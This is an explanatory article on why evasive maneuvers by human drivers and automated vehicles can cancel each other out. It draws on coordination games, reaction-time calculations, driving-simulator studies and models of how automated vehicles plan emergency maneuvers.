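# When evasive maneuvers by humans and automated vehicles collide

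## Why can two attempts to avoid a crash cause one?

When two road users are about to collide, each may try to get out of the other's way, and the two attempts can put them back on a collision course. This happens on foot when two people meet head-on on a pavement, both step toward the same side of it, and then both stop or step back before getting past. Two drivers who meet head-on in one lane must also choose a side, but they are moving at more than ten times walking speed and rarely get a second try. If one driver is a person and the other is a computer, the choice is the same, but they may differ in how fast they react and which way they tend to go.

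Psychologists have reproduced the pavement version in the laboratory. In *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015) had 17 pairs of students walk toward each other. When the students chose their own side, they made 57 false starts in 272 passes, moving to one side and then passing on the other. When the experimenter told each walker in advance which side to take, they made none in another 272. The students were equally agile in both conditions, so the errors came from not knowing the other person's choice. In the false starts, the second walker began to move sideways about half a second after the first, toward the same side, so the matching steps were not just coincidence. Honma and colleagues concluded that one person's step tends to prompt the other to step the same way.

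In *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026) found hesitation of this kind in 8 to 9% of passes. They counted pairs, while the earlier team counted individuals, and used a different measure, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

No one in the 2015 trials touched anyone else. A walker can stop within a step or so, but a car at 40 mph needs about 20 metres of hard braking on a dry road, plus the distance it travels before the brakes come on.

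### Terms, and who is involved

An *evasive maneuver* is braking, steering or accelerating to avoid an imminent collision. *Time to collision* is the time left before impact if both parties keep their current speed and course. *Mutual evasion* occurs when two parties start evasive maneuvers so close together in time that neither can respond to the other's before starting its own.

Hancock and de Ridder (2003), in *Behavioral accident avoidance science*, proposed that vehicles often collide because each driver acts within the other's response time and the two actions cancel out. They expected this timing to be rare, which fits with how few crashes occur relative to the number of opportunities for one. A driver in their linked-simulator experiment described steering right, then left, as the oncoming car seemed to follow.

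An *automated driving system* (ADS) is hardware and software that does all of the driving, at least under set conditions, such as on motorways or within one city. Cruise control and lane keeping are not ADSs, because a person is still driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* reports that new United Nations rules define an ADS in nearly the same words and exclude choosing the destination and route from the driving task. On 28 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) received a draft regulation on approving vehicles with an ADS. Countries have six months to object, and that period was still open in early December.

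The other party to a mutual evasion is often an oncoming driver, the easiest case to analyse. A pedestrian or cyclist has more options than a driver. Someone on foot can stop, turn back or hurry on, so a vehicle that swerves to pass behind a pedestrian may meet them stepping back. The driver behind has to cope with whatever the automated vehicle does to avoid somebody else. The automated vehicle's occupant may also grab the wheel or stamp on the brake, so that the person and the automation are both controlling the car. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) measures that kind of conflict in partially automated driving by multiplying the person's steering torque by the automation's whenever the two pull in opposite directions with more than a slight force.

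### The choice of side as a coordination game

In a simplified head-on case, each driver swerves to their own right or their own left. If both go right or both go left, they move apart and pass. If one goes right and the other left, they move toward the same side of the road and collide.

Game theorists call this a coordination game. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the standard form, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis: two players each choose A or B, and each scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Neither option is better in itself. Unlike in the better-known game of chicken, where each driver wants the other to give way, both drivers here want the same outcome, but they can still fail to reach it.

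Suppose the human goes right with probability *p* and the automated vehicle goes right with probability *q*. They collide if the human goes right and the vehicle left, which has probability *p*(1−*q*), or if the vehicle goes right and the human left, which has probability *q*(1−*p*). The total is

*p*(1−*q*) + *q*(1−*p*).

When *p* is 0.9, a vehicle that also goes right nine times in ten has a collision probability of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. That probability falls to 0.10 if the vehicle always goes right and rises to 0.90 if it always goes left. The table also shows two other values of *p*.

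| Chance that the human goes right | Vehicle always goes right | Vehicle goes right as often as the human | Vehicle always goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, a vehicle that faithfully reproduces human behaviour, including its variety, has a higher crash risk than one that always takes the more common side. Rewriting the formula as *p* + *q*(1−2*p*) shows why. When *p* is above one half, the second term is negative and every increase in *q* lowers the risk, so the best *q* is 1. The remaining risk is 1−*p*, the chance that this particular human takes the less common side. No fixed rule can do better. To reduce the risk further, the vehicle needs some information about what this driver is going to do, or the driver needs some about the vehicle. If people are equally likely to go either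 way, as in the top row, the choice of rule makes no difference.

The value of 0.9 is an illustration. The middle row uses a measured preference from *Go left or right?* (2019), which reports that 68.75% of walkers detoured to the right when a crowd crossed a circle from all sides at once. The walkers were neither drivers nor pairs meeting head-on, so the figure shows only that a real preference can be well below 0.9.

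The situation in the right-hand column can arise when a road has more room on one side, even though nobody would design a vehicle to go the wrong way on purpose. The vehicle's left and the oncoming driver's right are the same side of the road. If that side has a wide shoulder and the other has a row of parked lorries, both have good reason to head for the shoulder, and each would be right to do so if the other stayed put.

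#### Where a preference comes from

The formula has a precedent in work on pedestrians. Helbing's *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* gives two walkers the same probability *p* of going right, so their chance of failure is *w* = 2*p*(1−*p*), which is never more than one half. Walkers who fail try again, and they need 1/(1−*w*) attempts on average. That is two attempts if they choose at random, and about 1.2 if each goes right nine times in ten. A shared preference for either side therefore reduces the number of attempts they need.

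Helbing also modelled how such a preference could arise without anyone deciding on it. The more people pass on the right, the more often passing on the right works, and the more people learn to do it. Random choice moves the population back toward an even split. If this effect is less than half as strong as the learning, the even split is unstable and the population comes to favour one side. For overtaking, where the person in front need not do anything, the model produces no preference.

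Experimental evidence supports part of this. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, filmed 40 people in a corridor in Bordeaux. Walkers tended slightly to pass a standing person on the right, and the tendency was clearly stronger when the other person was also walking. The team suggested that this preference is a convention, meaning a habit that is useful because others share it.

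The rule of the road is also a convention in that sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses driving on the right in the United States as an example. But people who drive on the right don't necessarily swerve right, so *p* can't simply be taken from the traffic code. Moussaïd and colleagues point out that pedestrians in some parts of Great Britain keep to the right although cars there drive on the left. The rule of the road also specifies where to drive in normal traffic. Once a car is in the wrong lane, somebody has already broken the rule, and it no longer determines where that car will go next.

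#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the two choices are independent, but they weren't for the walkers who followed each other or the two drivers heading for the same shoulder. Dependence can help as well as hurt. If each party could see which way the other was leaning, they could match every time.

It also assumes there is no time for a second correction, which walkers usually have. With *p* and *q* both at 0.9 and a second, equally independent attempt, the chance of failing twice would be 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%.

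The remaining assumptions are that braking alone won't prevent the collision, that both parties swerve, that both sides are open, and that a mismatch always ends in a crash. Real encounters don't always fit these assumptions, and whether a swerve works can depend on what the other party does afterwards. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes an early simulator study by Lechner and Malaterre, who recalculated their drivers' maneuvers with the other car following a different path and found that the collision results changed significantly. A swerve that looks foolish in hindsight may have been a reasonable choice when the driver made it.

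### How delay makes it worse

At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second, so two cars approaching each other at that speed close at about 36 metres a second. Johnson and colleagues report that drivers studied by Lechner and Malaterre took around 0.8 seconds to lift off the accelerator or steer and about 1 second to brake. A driver who needs one second to respond is reacting to where the cars were when they were about 36 metres farther apart.

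Computers react much faster than human drivers. *REACT* (2025), a research prototype for collision avoidance, responded in 35 to 50 milliseconds on average. In that time, the same two cars get less than 2 metres closer. A complete vehicle is slower because it must also confirm that the threat is real, and its steering and tyres take time to build up force. This example still assumes a 50-millisecond response, to show how much the automated vehicle could gain by reacting quickly.

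Suppose the two cars are in line when they come into view of each other, 1.5 seconds before impact, and neither brakes. Each is 2 metres wide and can accelerate sideways at up to 6 metres per second squared, the limit that Johnson and colleagues assumed for a driver's own car in their calculations. The automated vehicle swerves 2.2 metres to its left, just enough to clear the other car, while the human swerves right.

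| Seconds after first sight | Distance between the cars | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 m | The cars come into view |
| 0.05 | 52 m | The automated vehicle starts to swerve |
| 0.35 | 41 m | It has moved 27 cm sideways, perhaps enough for a person to notice |
| 0.80 | 25 m | The human starts to swerve, in response to the scene at 0 seconds |
| 1.15 | 13 m | The human can first respond to the vehicle's swerve |
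| 1.50 | 0 m | The cars meet |

If the human had steered straight, the cars would have passed about 20 centimetres apart. Instead, the human's car has moved about 1.5 metres to the same side by the time they meet, and they collide. Even if the human reverses the steering as early as possible, the car is about 0.7 metres over, and the cars still collide. Each maneuver was sensible, but the second cancelled the effect of the first.

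Even if the automated vehicle reacts instantly to the human's swerve, it can't prevent the crash, because by then its tyres limit how quickly it can change direction. At 0.8 seconds it is already about 1.6 metres over and still moving sideways, and even with full steering the other way it would be about 2 metres over at impact.

When both parties spot the danger at the same moment, the human's first move is a response to the situation before the automated vehicle did anything. Cutting the vehicle's reaction time from 50 milliseconds to 5 would start its swerve a little earlier, but the human's first move would still not take that swerve into account. The vehicle's speed does help when the human moves first, because a vehicle that has not yet committed to a maneuver can detect the human's move almost at once. Two human drivers who each need 0.8 seconds to react don't have this advantage. If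 they start their maneuvers within 0.8 seconds of each other, both can move without taking the other's maneuver into account, whichever of them goes first.

#### When a faster reaction does help

A quick reaction helps most when it leaves the human time to look. If the automated vehicle detects the other car four seconds before impact and swerves at once, it can finish in about 1.3 seconds. The human then has 2.7 seconds to see that the vehicle has clearly moved to one side, and needs only about one second to respond. Seeing the danger first matters more here than reacting a few hundredths of a second faster.

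The vehicle could also wait for the human to choose a side. In the example above, suppose it keeps straight until the human starts to swerve, recognises the movement within 0.1 seconds and goes the other way. The cars would be about 2.5 metres apart sideways when they meet, and would pass. If recognition takes 0.3 seconds, they would be slightly less than 2 metres apart and would clip each other. Waiting therefore needs very good sensing, and if the human freezes, the vehicle has lost the time in which its own swerve would have worked. A vehicle that keeps revising its choice can also switch sides repeatedly, a known problem for robots moving among people.

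Extra time does not always help when both parties are still undecided. Honma and colleagues found the most false starts when walkers had 2 metres of free space instead of 20 centimetres, but only if the pair were also walking in step and had started on different feet. In pilot trials by Sato and colleagues, however, people at distances of 1.4 and 2 metres avoided each other so easily that they did not hesitate often. The results are not strictly contradictory, because only Honma's team controlled the walkers' rhythm. Extra time may help once one party has shown which way it is going, but before that it may just give each more opportunity to follow the other.

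### When no conflict arises

Often the two responses are compatible. In the simplest case, both drivers brake and keep straight. Neither driver's braking interferes with the other's, and neither has to guess which way the other will swerve.

Whether braking is enough depends on speed and distance. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, each car needs 20 metres to stop from 40 mph. A human who takes one second to react travels another 18 metres before braking, and the automated vehicle travels another 1 metre, so the two can stop short of each other if they start about 59 metres apart. That is roughly 1.6 seconds before collision, so at this speed on a dry road, they are forced to choose a side only within a fairly narrow range of times below that. At 60 mph each, they need about 118 metres, or 2.2 seconds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Johnson and colleagues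 cite an analysis that also found braking more often avoids a crash at low speed, and swerving at high speed. Braking too late to prevent a crash still makes it less violent.

Mutual evasion requires both parties to act. A driver who is asleep or looking at a phone is dangerous, but will not counter the automated vehicle's swerve. Crash studies disagree widely on how often drivers take evasive action, so it is hard to say how often only one party acts. It is also safe for one vehicle to brake in its lane while the other driver steers around it, provided there is room to pass.

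At a junction, two cars can collide because both respond in the same way. If they are on course to reach the same point together and both slow equally without stopping, they still reach it together, only later. If only one slows, they miss. Hancock and de Ridder noted that drivers who approach a junction from equal distances tend to meet when they use the same strategy, but not when their strategies differ. If *p* and *q* now stand for the chances that each party slows, the collision probability becomes *pq* + (1−*p*)(1−*q*). This is the same game with the labels swapped for one of the players.

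Braking can also shift the danger to the driver behind. Hancock and de Ridder cite an older argument that drivers who react quickly to braking ahead have more rear-end collisions, because they leave the driver behind them less time to react. An automated vehicle that brakes within 50 milliseconds is an extreme case. A driver following it at 40 mph with a one-second gap is about 18 metres behind. If that driver takes one second to brake and then brakes just as hard, the gap shrinks by about 4 metres in that first second and to nothing by the time both vehicles have stopped.

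## How do people choose a way out in the last seconds?

Most driving simulators have room for only one driver. The other cars follow a fixed path or a program, so the experiment can't show what happens when two people try to avoid each other at once. Hancock and de Ridder solved this by linking two simulators, each built around a whole car, to a single virtual road. Their 46 participants, most of them in their early twenties, came in pairs and did not know they would meet each other on the road. A red light held both cars until both drivers were ready. After that, the drivers' only instructions were to speed up to 45 mph, drive safely and obey the traffic laws.

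In one scenario, 13 pairs of drivers approached a junction with no stop signs, where buildings blocked the view. No pair came closer than about 5.5 metres, measured between the middles of the cars, so the cars, which were 4.5 metres long, didn't touch. Twenty-two of the 26 drivers lifted off the accelerator, but only six braked. The drivers had chosen their own speeds, and any real difference in speed meant that one car had cleared the junction before the other arrived.

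### Two drivers in one lane

In the other, much more dangerous scenario, both drivers were in the middle lane of a three-lane one-way road, travelling toward each other, and a hill hid them from each other until they were 56 metres apart. They could see each other for about 1.2 seconds on average. Seventeen drivers swerved left, 14 swerved right and one kept straight. Only nine of the 32 touched the brake. Eight of the 16 pairs collided.

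A split of 17 to 14 is close to what coin tosses would produce. If drivers choose sides independently in those proportions, the coordination formula predicts collisions in just under half of all encounters, or about eight pairs in 16. The match with the real result is partly luck, because a sample this small could easily have produced five collisions or eleven, and whether two cars touch also depends on how far each has moved. Still, the result is what we would expect if drivers had no shared rule and no time to look.

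The hill trials are weaker evidence for Hancock and de Ridder's main idea, that each driver's avoiding action negates the other's. Hancock and de Ridder report a correlation of 0.95 between the two drivers' reaction times, and take this as a sign that the drivers' behaviour was linked. But both drivers first saw the danger at the same instant, and the timing of each driver's first action tracked that instant almost perfectly, so the correlation would appear even if neither had paid attention to what the other did. The direction of a swerve also did not seem to depend on the other driver's move.

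The driver who described the oncoming car following each change of direction came from a pair that the researchers left out of the main analysis. One of the two had driven much faster, so they met near the foot of the hill and could see each other for several seconds. A driver with 1.2 seconds has time for only one move, but these two had time to respond to each other, and they steered into each other's way. This is a single trial, but the only one in the experiment in which the drivers clearly reacted to each other.

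The participants' accounts were also unreliable. Of the 21 who said afterwards which way they had swerved, two were right. Four people who had collided reported that they hadn't.

Hancock and de Ridder recommend teaching drivers to swerve right in a head-on conflict, or left in countries that drive on the left. Both drivers would then follow the same rule and move toward the kerb, away from other oncoming traffic. Some participants said they had already learned to do this, but the group as a whole split almost evenly between left and right. The rule helps much less if only some drivers know it or remember it in time. The experiment did not compare trained drivers with untrained ones.

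### When the situation favours one driver

Drivers do much better when both can tell who should go first. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people drive toward a point where two lanes became one. If both drivers held their speed, they would collide. Neither had right of way, and they couldn't see or hear each other. They watched the road from above on a screen and controlled only the pedals.

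Each pair did this 110 times, with 11 combinations of starting position and speed. Drivers collided in 28 of the 990 trials. In five of the combinations, every trial without a collision ended with the same driver in front, whichever pair was driving. The driver whose car would be ahead at the merge point usually went first. The faster driver was less likely to go first, because the faster car had usually started farther back.

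When neither car had an advantage at the merge, each went first in about half the trials. This condition also took the longest to resolve and had the most collisions, five in 90 trials.

The drivers watched both cars approach through a tunnel before they gained control. In most of the trials that ended safely, their first inputs were compatible, with one driver speeding up as the other slowed down. They had formed compatible expectations from what they both saw, without exchanging any signal. But they had also met the same partner repeatedly, so some of this agreement may have come from learning each other's habits.

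The pedal data show that drivers held a pedal at one level until something prompted them to change, then moved quickly to another level. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it no longer is. Many models for planning an automated vehicle's movements assume instead that the human adjusts continuously to get the best result. A vehicle that relies on such a model may expect the human to respond to a small change in its path when the human is still carrying out a decision made a second earlier.

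*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (2023) builds on the same data. Each simulated driver in its model has a plan, a way to communicate it, a belief about what the other driver will do and a sense of how risky the situation is.

### Finding an escape path

In a head-on conflict, drivers can get a similar clue from the oncoming car's path. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 64 drivers at the University of Leeds. Each driver was surprised once by an oncoming car steering toward their lane. The time to collision at that moment was the same for everyone, but the car followed one of three paths.

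| Path of the oncoming car | Where the way out lay | Avoided a collision | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep: cuts across the driver's lane at a sharp angle | Behind it, toward the opposite lane | 19 | 2 |
| Medium: heads straight for the driver | Unclear | 3 | 19 |
| Shallow: enters only part of the lane | Past it, on the shoulder side | 20 | 1 |

With the same amount of warning, drivers succeeded nine times in ten on two of the other car's paths but failed nearly nine times in ten on the third, where the car headed straight for them. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference to uncertainty about where the other car will go. A car cutting steeply across will leave a gap behind it, and one that barely crosses the line will leave a gap beside the shoulder. A car heading straight for the driver might continue across, hold its course or turn back.

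The team used *reachable sets* to show which ways out existed. A reachable set contains all the positions and speeds that a road user could attain within a given time, under stated limits on how hard they can brake, accelerate and steer. Comparing the sets for the driver's car and the oncoming car shows whether there is an *escape path*, a place the driver could go that the other car could not reach in time. As the encounter unfolds, the oncoming car has less time to change course, so its set shrinks and an escape path may open up.

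A simplified calculation shows why the oncoming car's path matters so much. Let *D* be the sideways distance between the middles of the two cars when they meet, if neither steers any further. Let *T* be the time until they meet, *a* the driver's greatest sideways acceleration and *b* the oncoming car's. A driver who steers away as hard as possible moves ½*aT*² to the side, and the oncoming car can follow by ½*bT*². The smallest gap that the driver can be sure of is therefore

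*D* + ½(*a* − *b*)*T*².

Two cars that are each 2 metres wide miss each other if the sideways distance between their centres is more than 2 metres. When both can steer equally hard, the only distance guaranteed is *D*, the distance there would have been if neither had steered. So if the cars were on course to collide, even an early swerve can fail, because the other driver may swerve to the same side.

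Drivers find ways out because they can usually assume that the other car will do less than it physically could. A driver might steer at the limit of 6 metres per second squared and assume that the oncoming car will use at most half that. Steering one second before they meet then adds 1.5 metres to *D*. If the oncoming car was already going to pass 1 metre to one side, the gap is 2.5 metres and the cars miss. If it was heading straight for the driver, the gap is 1.5 metres and they may still hit. The steep and shallow paths gave drivers some *D* to start with, on one side or the other, but the medium path gave them almost none.

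By the same formula, a car that accelerates sideways at 6 metres per second squared moves 3 metres in one second but only 75 centimetres in half a second. A driver who waits until they can tell where the oncoming car is going may therefore have too little time left to avoid it.

#### The trouble with hindsight

Someone who reviews a crash knows which way the oncoming car went, but the driver had to choose before that was settled. Johnson and colleagues warn that this leads to *hindsight bias*, the habit of judging a decision by facts that only came out later.

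A fair judgment of a driver's evasive maneuver has to consider all the paths the oncoming car could plausibly have taken when the driver chose. Suppose a car is oncoming in the driver's lane, the driver brakes without swerving, and they crash. Swerving into the empty opposite lane looks better in hindsight, but if the other driver had noticed the mistake and steered back, the swerve would have caused a head-on collision with the swerving driver on the wrong side of the road. The same standard applies to automated vehicles, and to any comparison that credits one with avoiding a crash by a maneuver that worked only because the other party did one particular thing.

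### Braking, steering or waiting

Lechner and Malaterre (1991) judged drivers more harshly in an older simulator study, *Emergency Manuever Experimentation Using a Driving Simulator*. They confronted people with another vehicle 2.0, 2.4 or 2.8 seconds before a collision. Most braked, and only one in five avoided the collision. The researchers thought that more would have avoided it by swerving, and that reacting faster would have helped little. Their own recalculations with a different path for the other vehicle give reason for caution about the conclusion on swerving.

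In *What Does a Driver in Emergency Situation*, Malaterre (1989) described why people might brake first. Drivers in simulated emergencies preferred to brake, then swerve in front of or behind the obstacle if that still seemed necessary. Braking first gives drivers time to see what the other party does. It also lets them choose a side later, when they should know more but have less room to act.

It's less clear how urgency changes the choice. Schneider and Huestegge (2019), in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, summarise earlier experiments in which drivers were more likely to steer when they had less than 1.8 seconds or more than 2.2. Across the range that Lechner and Malaterre tested, that means drivers steer more often when they have more time. Johnson and colleagues also discuss a 2021 study of rear-end conflicts by Sarkar and colleagues, in which steering was instead associated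 with greater urgency.

Drivers may steer when they have plenty of time, because they can check that a side is clear, and also when they have almost none, because braking can't prevent the crash and steering is the only option left. A car braking ahead usually stays in its lane, and the lane beside it may be free, but a car coming from the side or the front may move into whichever gap the driver picks. A rule such as "people steer when it's urgent" would therefore be a poor basis for predicting what an oncoming driver will do.

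#### Which way people steer

Schneider and Huestegge also report that when drivers do steer around a moving obstacle, they tend to swerve in the direction it is moving, much as two people meeting on a pavement step to the same side. If drivers respond to an automated vehicle in the same way, they could steer toward the side it is swerving to. The tendency isn't universal, though. In the steep case at Leeds, most drivers went behind the oncoming car, against its direction of travel, perhaps because the gap there was easier to see.

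The pair's own experiment suggests that drivers react worse when they have to choose how to respond. Twenty drivers had to steer toward one symbol and away from another, each of which appeared 1.6 seconds ahead of them. Steering away took no longer than steering toward. But when either symbol could appear and drivers had to work out which rule applied, they responded more slowly and made more mistakes. They knew that the symbols were coming, and nothing bad happened if they got it wrong.

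The roadside also affects the choice. Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, combined simulator results with recordings of real driving. When an oncoming car crossed the centre line, drivers steered right if that side was clear. If there was any obstacle there, they rarely steered right and were likely to steer left. This may explain why Hancock and de Ridder's drivers split evenly, since they were on a one-way road with an open lane on each side and nothing about the road favoured either one. The probability that an oncoming driver will steer right can therefore change within a few metres, when a clear shoulder gives way to a barrier.

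#### Why people wait

Muttart and colleagues also found that drivers in head-on conflicts do not react as soon as they see the other car cross the line. When it crossed 2.5 seconds before impact, they began to brake 1.5 seconds after the crossing, about 1.0 second before impact. When it crossed about 3.5 seconds before impact, they waited about 0.7 seconds longer, braking 2.2 seconds after the crossing and 1.3 seconds before impact.

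The Leeds drivers waited even longer, first responding roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the oncoming car began to steer toward them. Moving a foot or turning a wheel takes less time than that. Waiting can make sense because most oncoming cars that drift over the line drift back, and a driver who swerves at once may turn a harmless mistake into a crash.

Muttart and colleagues found that when the oncoming driver returned to the proper lane, waiting was associated with successful avoidance. This partly reflects the choice of cases, since waiting is bound to look good when the danger goes away. If the other driver keeps coming, waiting uses up the time needed to escape, and drivers can't tell which will happen when they start waiting.

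The delay could give a fast automated vehicle time to show which way it is going before the human chooses. But the delay varied widely between drivers, with a standard deviation half the mean, so the human might already have chosen by then.

### A model of the whole decision

Most models of collision avoidance cover one part of it, such as how long a driver takes to brake. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model meant to predict when a driver reacts, which maneuver the driver chooses and how forcefully the driver carries it out. Four of the seven authors work at the robotaxi company Waymo, which uses the model as a reference driver under the name ReD (Waymo, 2026).

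*Active inference* is a theory from computational neuroscience. It treats an organism as acting to keep surprise low, where surprise includes both unexpected and unwanted events. A driver expects to stay in lane and wants not to crash, so an oncoming car in that lane is surprising in both senses. The model calculates an *expected free energy* for each plan. This value is lower when the plan's likely results are closer to what the driver wants, and when the plan would provide useful information. The simulated driver repeats the following steps many times.

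1. It observes how large the other car appears and how fast its image is growing. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, closing at speed *v*, the image grows at roughly *wv*/*d*². Twice as far away, it grows a quarter as fast, and below a threshold the driver notices no growth at all.
2. It generates many possible futures for the other car, with some random variation. These favour futures in which the car obeys the rules of the road, such as staying in lane. Once the car has broken a rule, the model gives more weight to futures in which it carries on doing so.
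3. It works out how badly the current plan would turn out across those futures, and adds the result to a running total. As long as the total is below a threshold, it keeps the plan.
4. When the total reaches the threshold, it tries out a limited number of new plans and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy. Staying in lane, keeping speed and avoiding harsh control all count in a plan's favour, as well as avoiding or softening a crash.
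5. It carries out the first part of the plan. Moving from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

The running total in the third step delays the reaction. In one simulation, a simulated driver was following 1.5 seconds behind another car at 15 metres per second when the car ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to switch pedals, so it began to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

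#### How well it fits

The first test repeated this rear-end situation 896 times with different speeds and gaps. The model braked later when the gap was longer, as human drivers did in earlier research. It tended to brake at low speeds and to swerve, or brake and swerve together, at high speeds. Schumann and colleagues could find no human data detailed enough to check this effect of speed properly.

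The second test recreated the Leeds experiment. The model collided in 82% of the medium cases, compared with 19 of 22 people, and in 6% of the shallow cases, compared with 1 of 21 people. In one medium run, it first braked sharply and steered slightly toward the shoulder, because it predicted that the oncoming car would return to its own lane. It revised the plan three more times, but by the last revision it could no longer avoid a collision. The model matched people's timing less well than their outcomes. In the shallow case, it usually steered at least half a second later than they did.

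Schumann and colleagues had adjusted the model by hand to match people in these first two situations, so agreement there is only limited evidence that it works in general. For a stricter third test, they kept the same settings and compared the model with people in a Canadian simulator study, in which a car turned right on a red light into the participant's lane. Both the people and the model usually got past if that car had first stopped at the line, but often crashed if it came through without stopping. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the people's, though each version of the scenario had only 26 participants.

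Removing parts of the model one at a time gives some idea of why people crash. Without the random variation in its predictions, the simulated driver reacted sooner in the Leeds scenario, steered toward the opposite lane on nearly every path and never crashed. So there was a physical way out even in the medium case, but with the variation, the simulated driver wasn't confident enough to take it. The driver that never crashed was also overconfident. It did well because the oncoming car always stayed on its path, and Schumann and colleagues point out that it could have steered into a collision if that car had turned back.

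Removing the assumption that others obey the rules let the model avoid nearly every collision at the junction, because it no longer predicted that the turning car would give way. The change also made the model far too cautious in ordinary driving. In the Leeds scenario, it reduced crashes on the medium path but increased them on the shallow one.

Reacting at once also had mixed results. A version that re-planned at every step, with no running total, avoided every crash with the car that turned without stopping. On the shallow path, however, it braked so early that it stopped while still partly in the oncoming car's way. By the time it was clear which side was safe, the stopped car could no longer steer out of the way.

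The model's collision rate in the medium case fell from 82% to 52% when it evaluated ten times as many plans. If the model describes people accurately, some of these crashes happen because drivers have too little time to think of a better plan, and the rest because they don't know what the other car will do. An automated vehicle can compare far more plans in the same time, but more computing does not remove the uncertainty about which way the other driver will turn.

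### When the other car follows a script

In the Leeds, Canadian, and Lechner and Malaterre experiments, the other vehicle did not react to the participant. Every participant therefore faced the same danger, which makes the results easy to compare, but the experiments could not show what happens when both drivers try to evade. A participant who swerved into a clear gap always escaped, because the other vehicle never swerved into it too. Real drivers would sometimes have done so, and at other times they would have braked or turned back, preventing a crash that happened in the simulator.

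The active inference model has the same limitation, because its simulated driver assumes that the other vehicle will not react to its movements. If two copies of the model met in one lane, neither would allow for the other's attempt to get out of the way. In an earlier version of the paper, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) also note that real drivers can honk, flash their headlights or move over early to show what they intend, and that the model includes none of this. They plan to add other road users who react.

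In the two experiments that put a person in each car, only one pair of drivers had both a choice of side and time to respond to the other person's choice, and Hancock and de Ridder set that pair aside. Drivers can follow each other's moves only when they have both. The other drivers on the hill could steer but had time for only one move, and those at the merge had several seconds but could not steer. Hancock and de Ridder planned further trials with a reshaped hill and simulated fog, to give pairs longer in view of each other.

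## How does an automated vehicle choose its emergency maneuver?

An automated vehicle repeats the same decision cycle many times during an evasive maneuver, and it can change course each time.

1. It detects what is around it. Software combines the data from cameras, radar and other sensors into one picture of the road, with the position and speed of everything on it.
2. It predicts where each road user may go, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each.
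3. It generates paths that it could take itself and scores them against those predictions.
4. It starts to follow the path with the best score, using the steering, brakes and accelerator.
5. A fraction of a second later, it starts again with new measurements.

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes software that the company Motional used to drive a car in dense city traffic. The software generates a varied set of paths, and a simple safety filter removes the unsafe ones. A learned model then scores the rest, and the car follows the path with the best score. The team trained the model by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from examples of driving what the driver was trying to achieve.

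An automated vehicle can score a maneuver by its expected harm. If the other party may take path *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and maneuver *m* would then cause harm *h*(*m*, *i*), the expected harm is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>* × *h*(*m*, *i*) over all paths. The *optimal maneuver* is the one with the lowest expected harm, but it is optimal only according to the vehicle's predictions.

Suppose an oncoming car has drifted into an automated vehicle's lane and there is no shoulder. The vehicle can brake in its lane or swerve into the empty opposite lane. Let *p* be the probability that the other car keeps coming, and suppose a full-speed crash causes 100 units of harm and a crash after hard braking causes 40. Braking causes harm only if the other car keeps coming, so its expected harm is 40*p*. Swerving causes harm only if the other driver steers back, so its expected harm is 100(1−*p*).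 Braking is therefore better only when *p* is below about 0.71. If the estimate of *p* rises from 0.70 to 0.73 from one planning cycle to the next, the vehicle switches from braking to swerving. A penalty for changing plans would make such reversals rarer, but it would also keep the vehicle longer on a plan that had stopped working.

### A second planner for emergencies

Comparing many paths with many predictions takes time, and the main planner may be wrong. Some systems therefore run a second, simpler planner in parallel, which considers only a few maneuvers and checks only for imminent collisions. If it detects one, it takes over. Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in ordinary cars, with a human driver in place of the main planner.

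Lowe and Guvenç (2021), in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, argue for a dedicated emergency system because the task differs from everyday avoidance. Steering around a parked van takes a small change of path, whereas an emergency at motorway speed or on a slippery road calls for faster decisions and may use nearly all the tyres' grip. The planner also needs to know how much grip is available. By Lowe and Guvenç's friction values, a car on packed snow can accelerate sideways at only 2 to 3 metres per second squared, which moves it 1 to 1.5 metres in a second. On a dry road it could move three or four times as far.

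Their review treats the emergency as an obstacle in the road, and leaves out game theory and methods for predicting what others will do. A vehicle can avoid a fallen ladder without these methods, but it may need them to avoid an oncoming driver, who may be about to swerve too. A handover between planners can also confuse the other driver. If the main planner has begun to steer left and the emergency planner then steers right, the other driver sees the vehicle change direction for no visible reason.

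Both kinds of planner need some assumption about the human, and the most common ones fail in different ways.

### The human as an object on a fixed path

The simplest assumption is that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) reports that the museum guide robots RHINO and MINERVA treated visitors as obstacles that did not react to them, and served thousands of tour requests in the late 1990s.

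Robot designers often express this assumption as a *velocity obstacle*, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other party kept its current velocity. For two round robots A and B, a velocity *v*<sub>A</sub> is in the set if, at some future time *t*, the relative movement (*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>)*t* brings their centres closer than the sum of their radii. Robot A picks the velocity outside the set that is closest to the one that leads to its goal.

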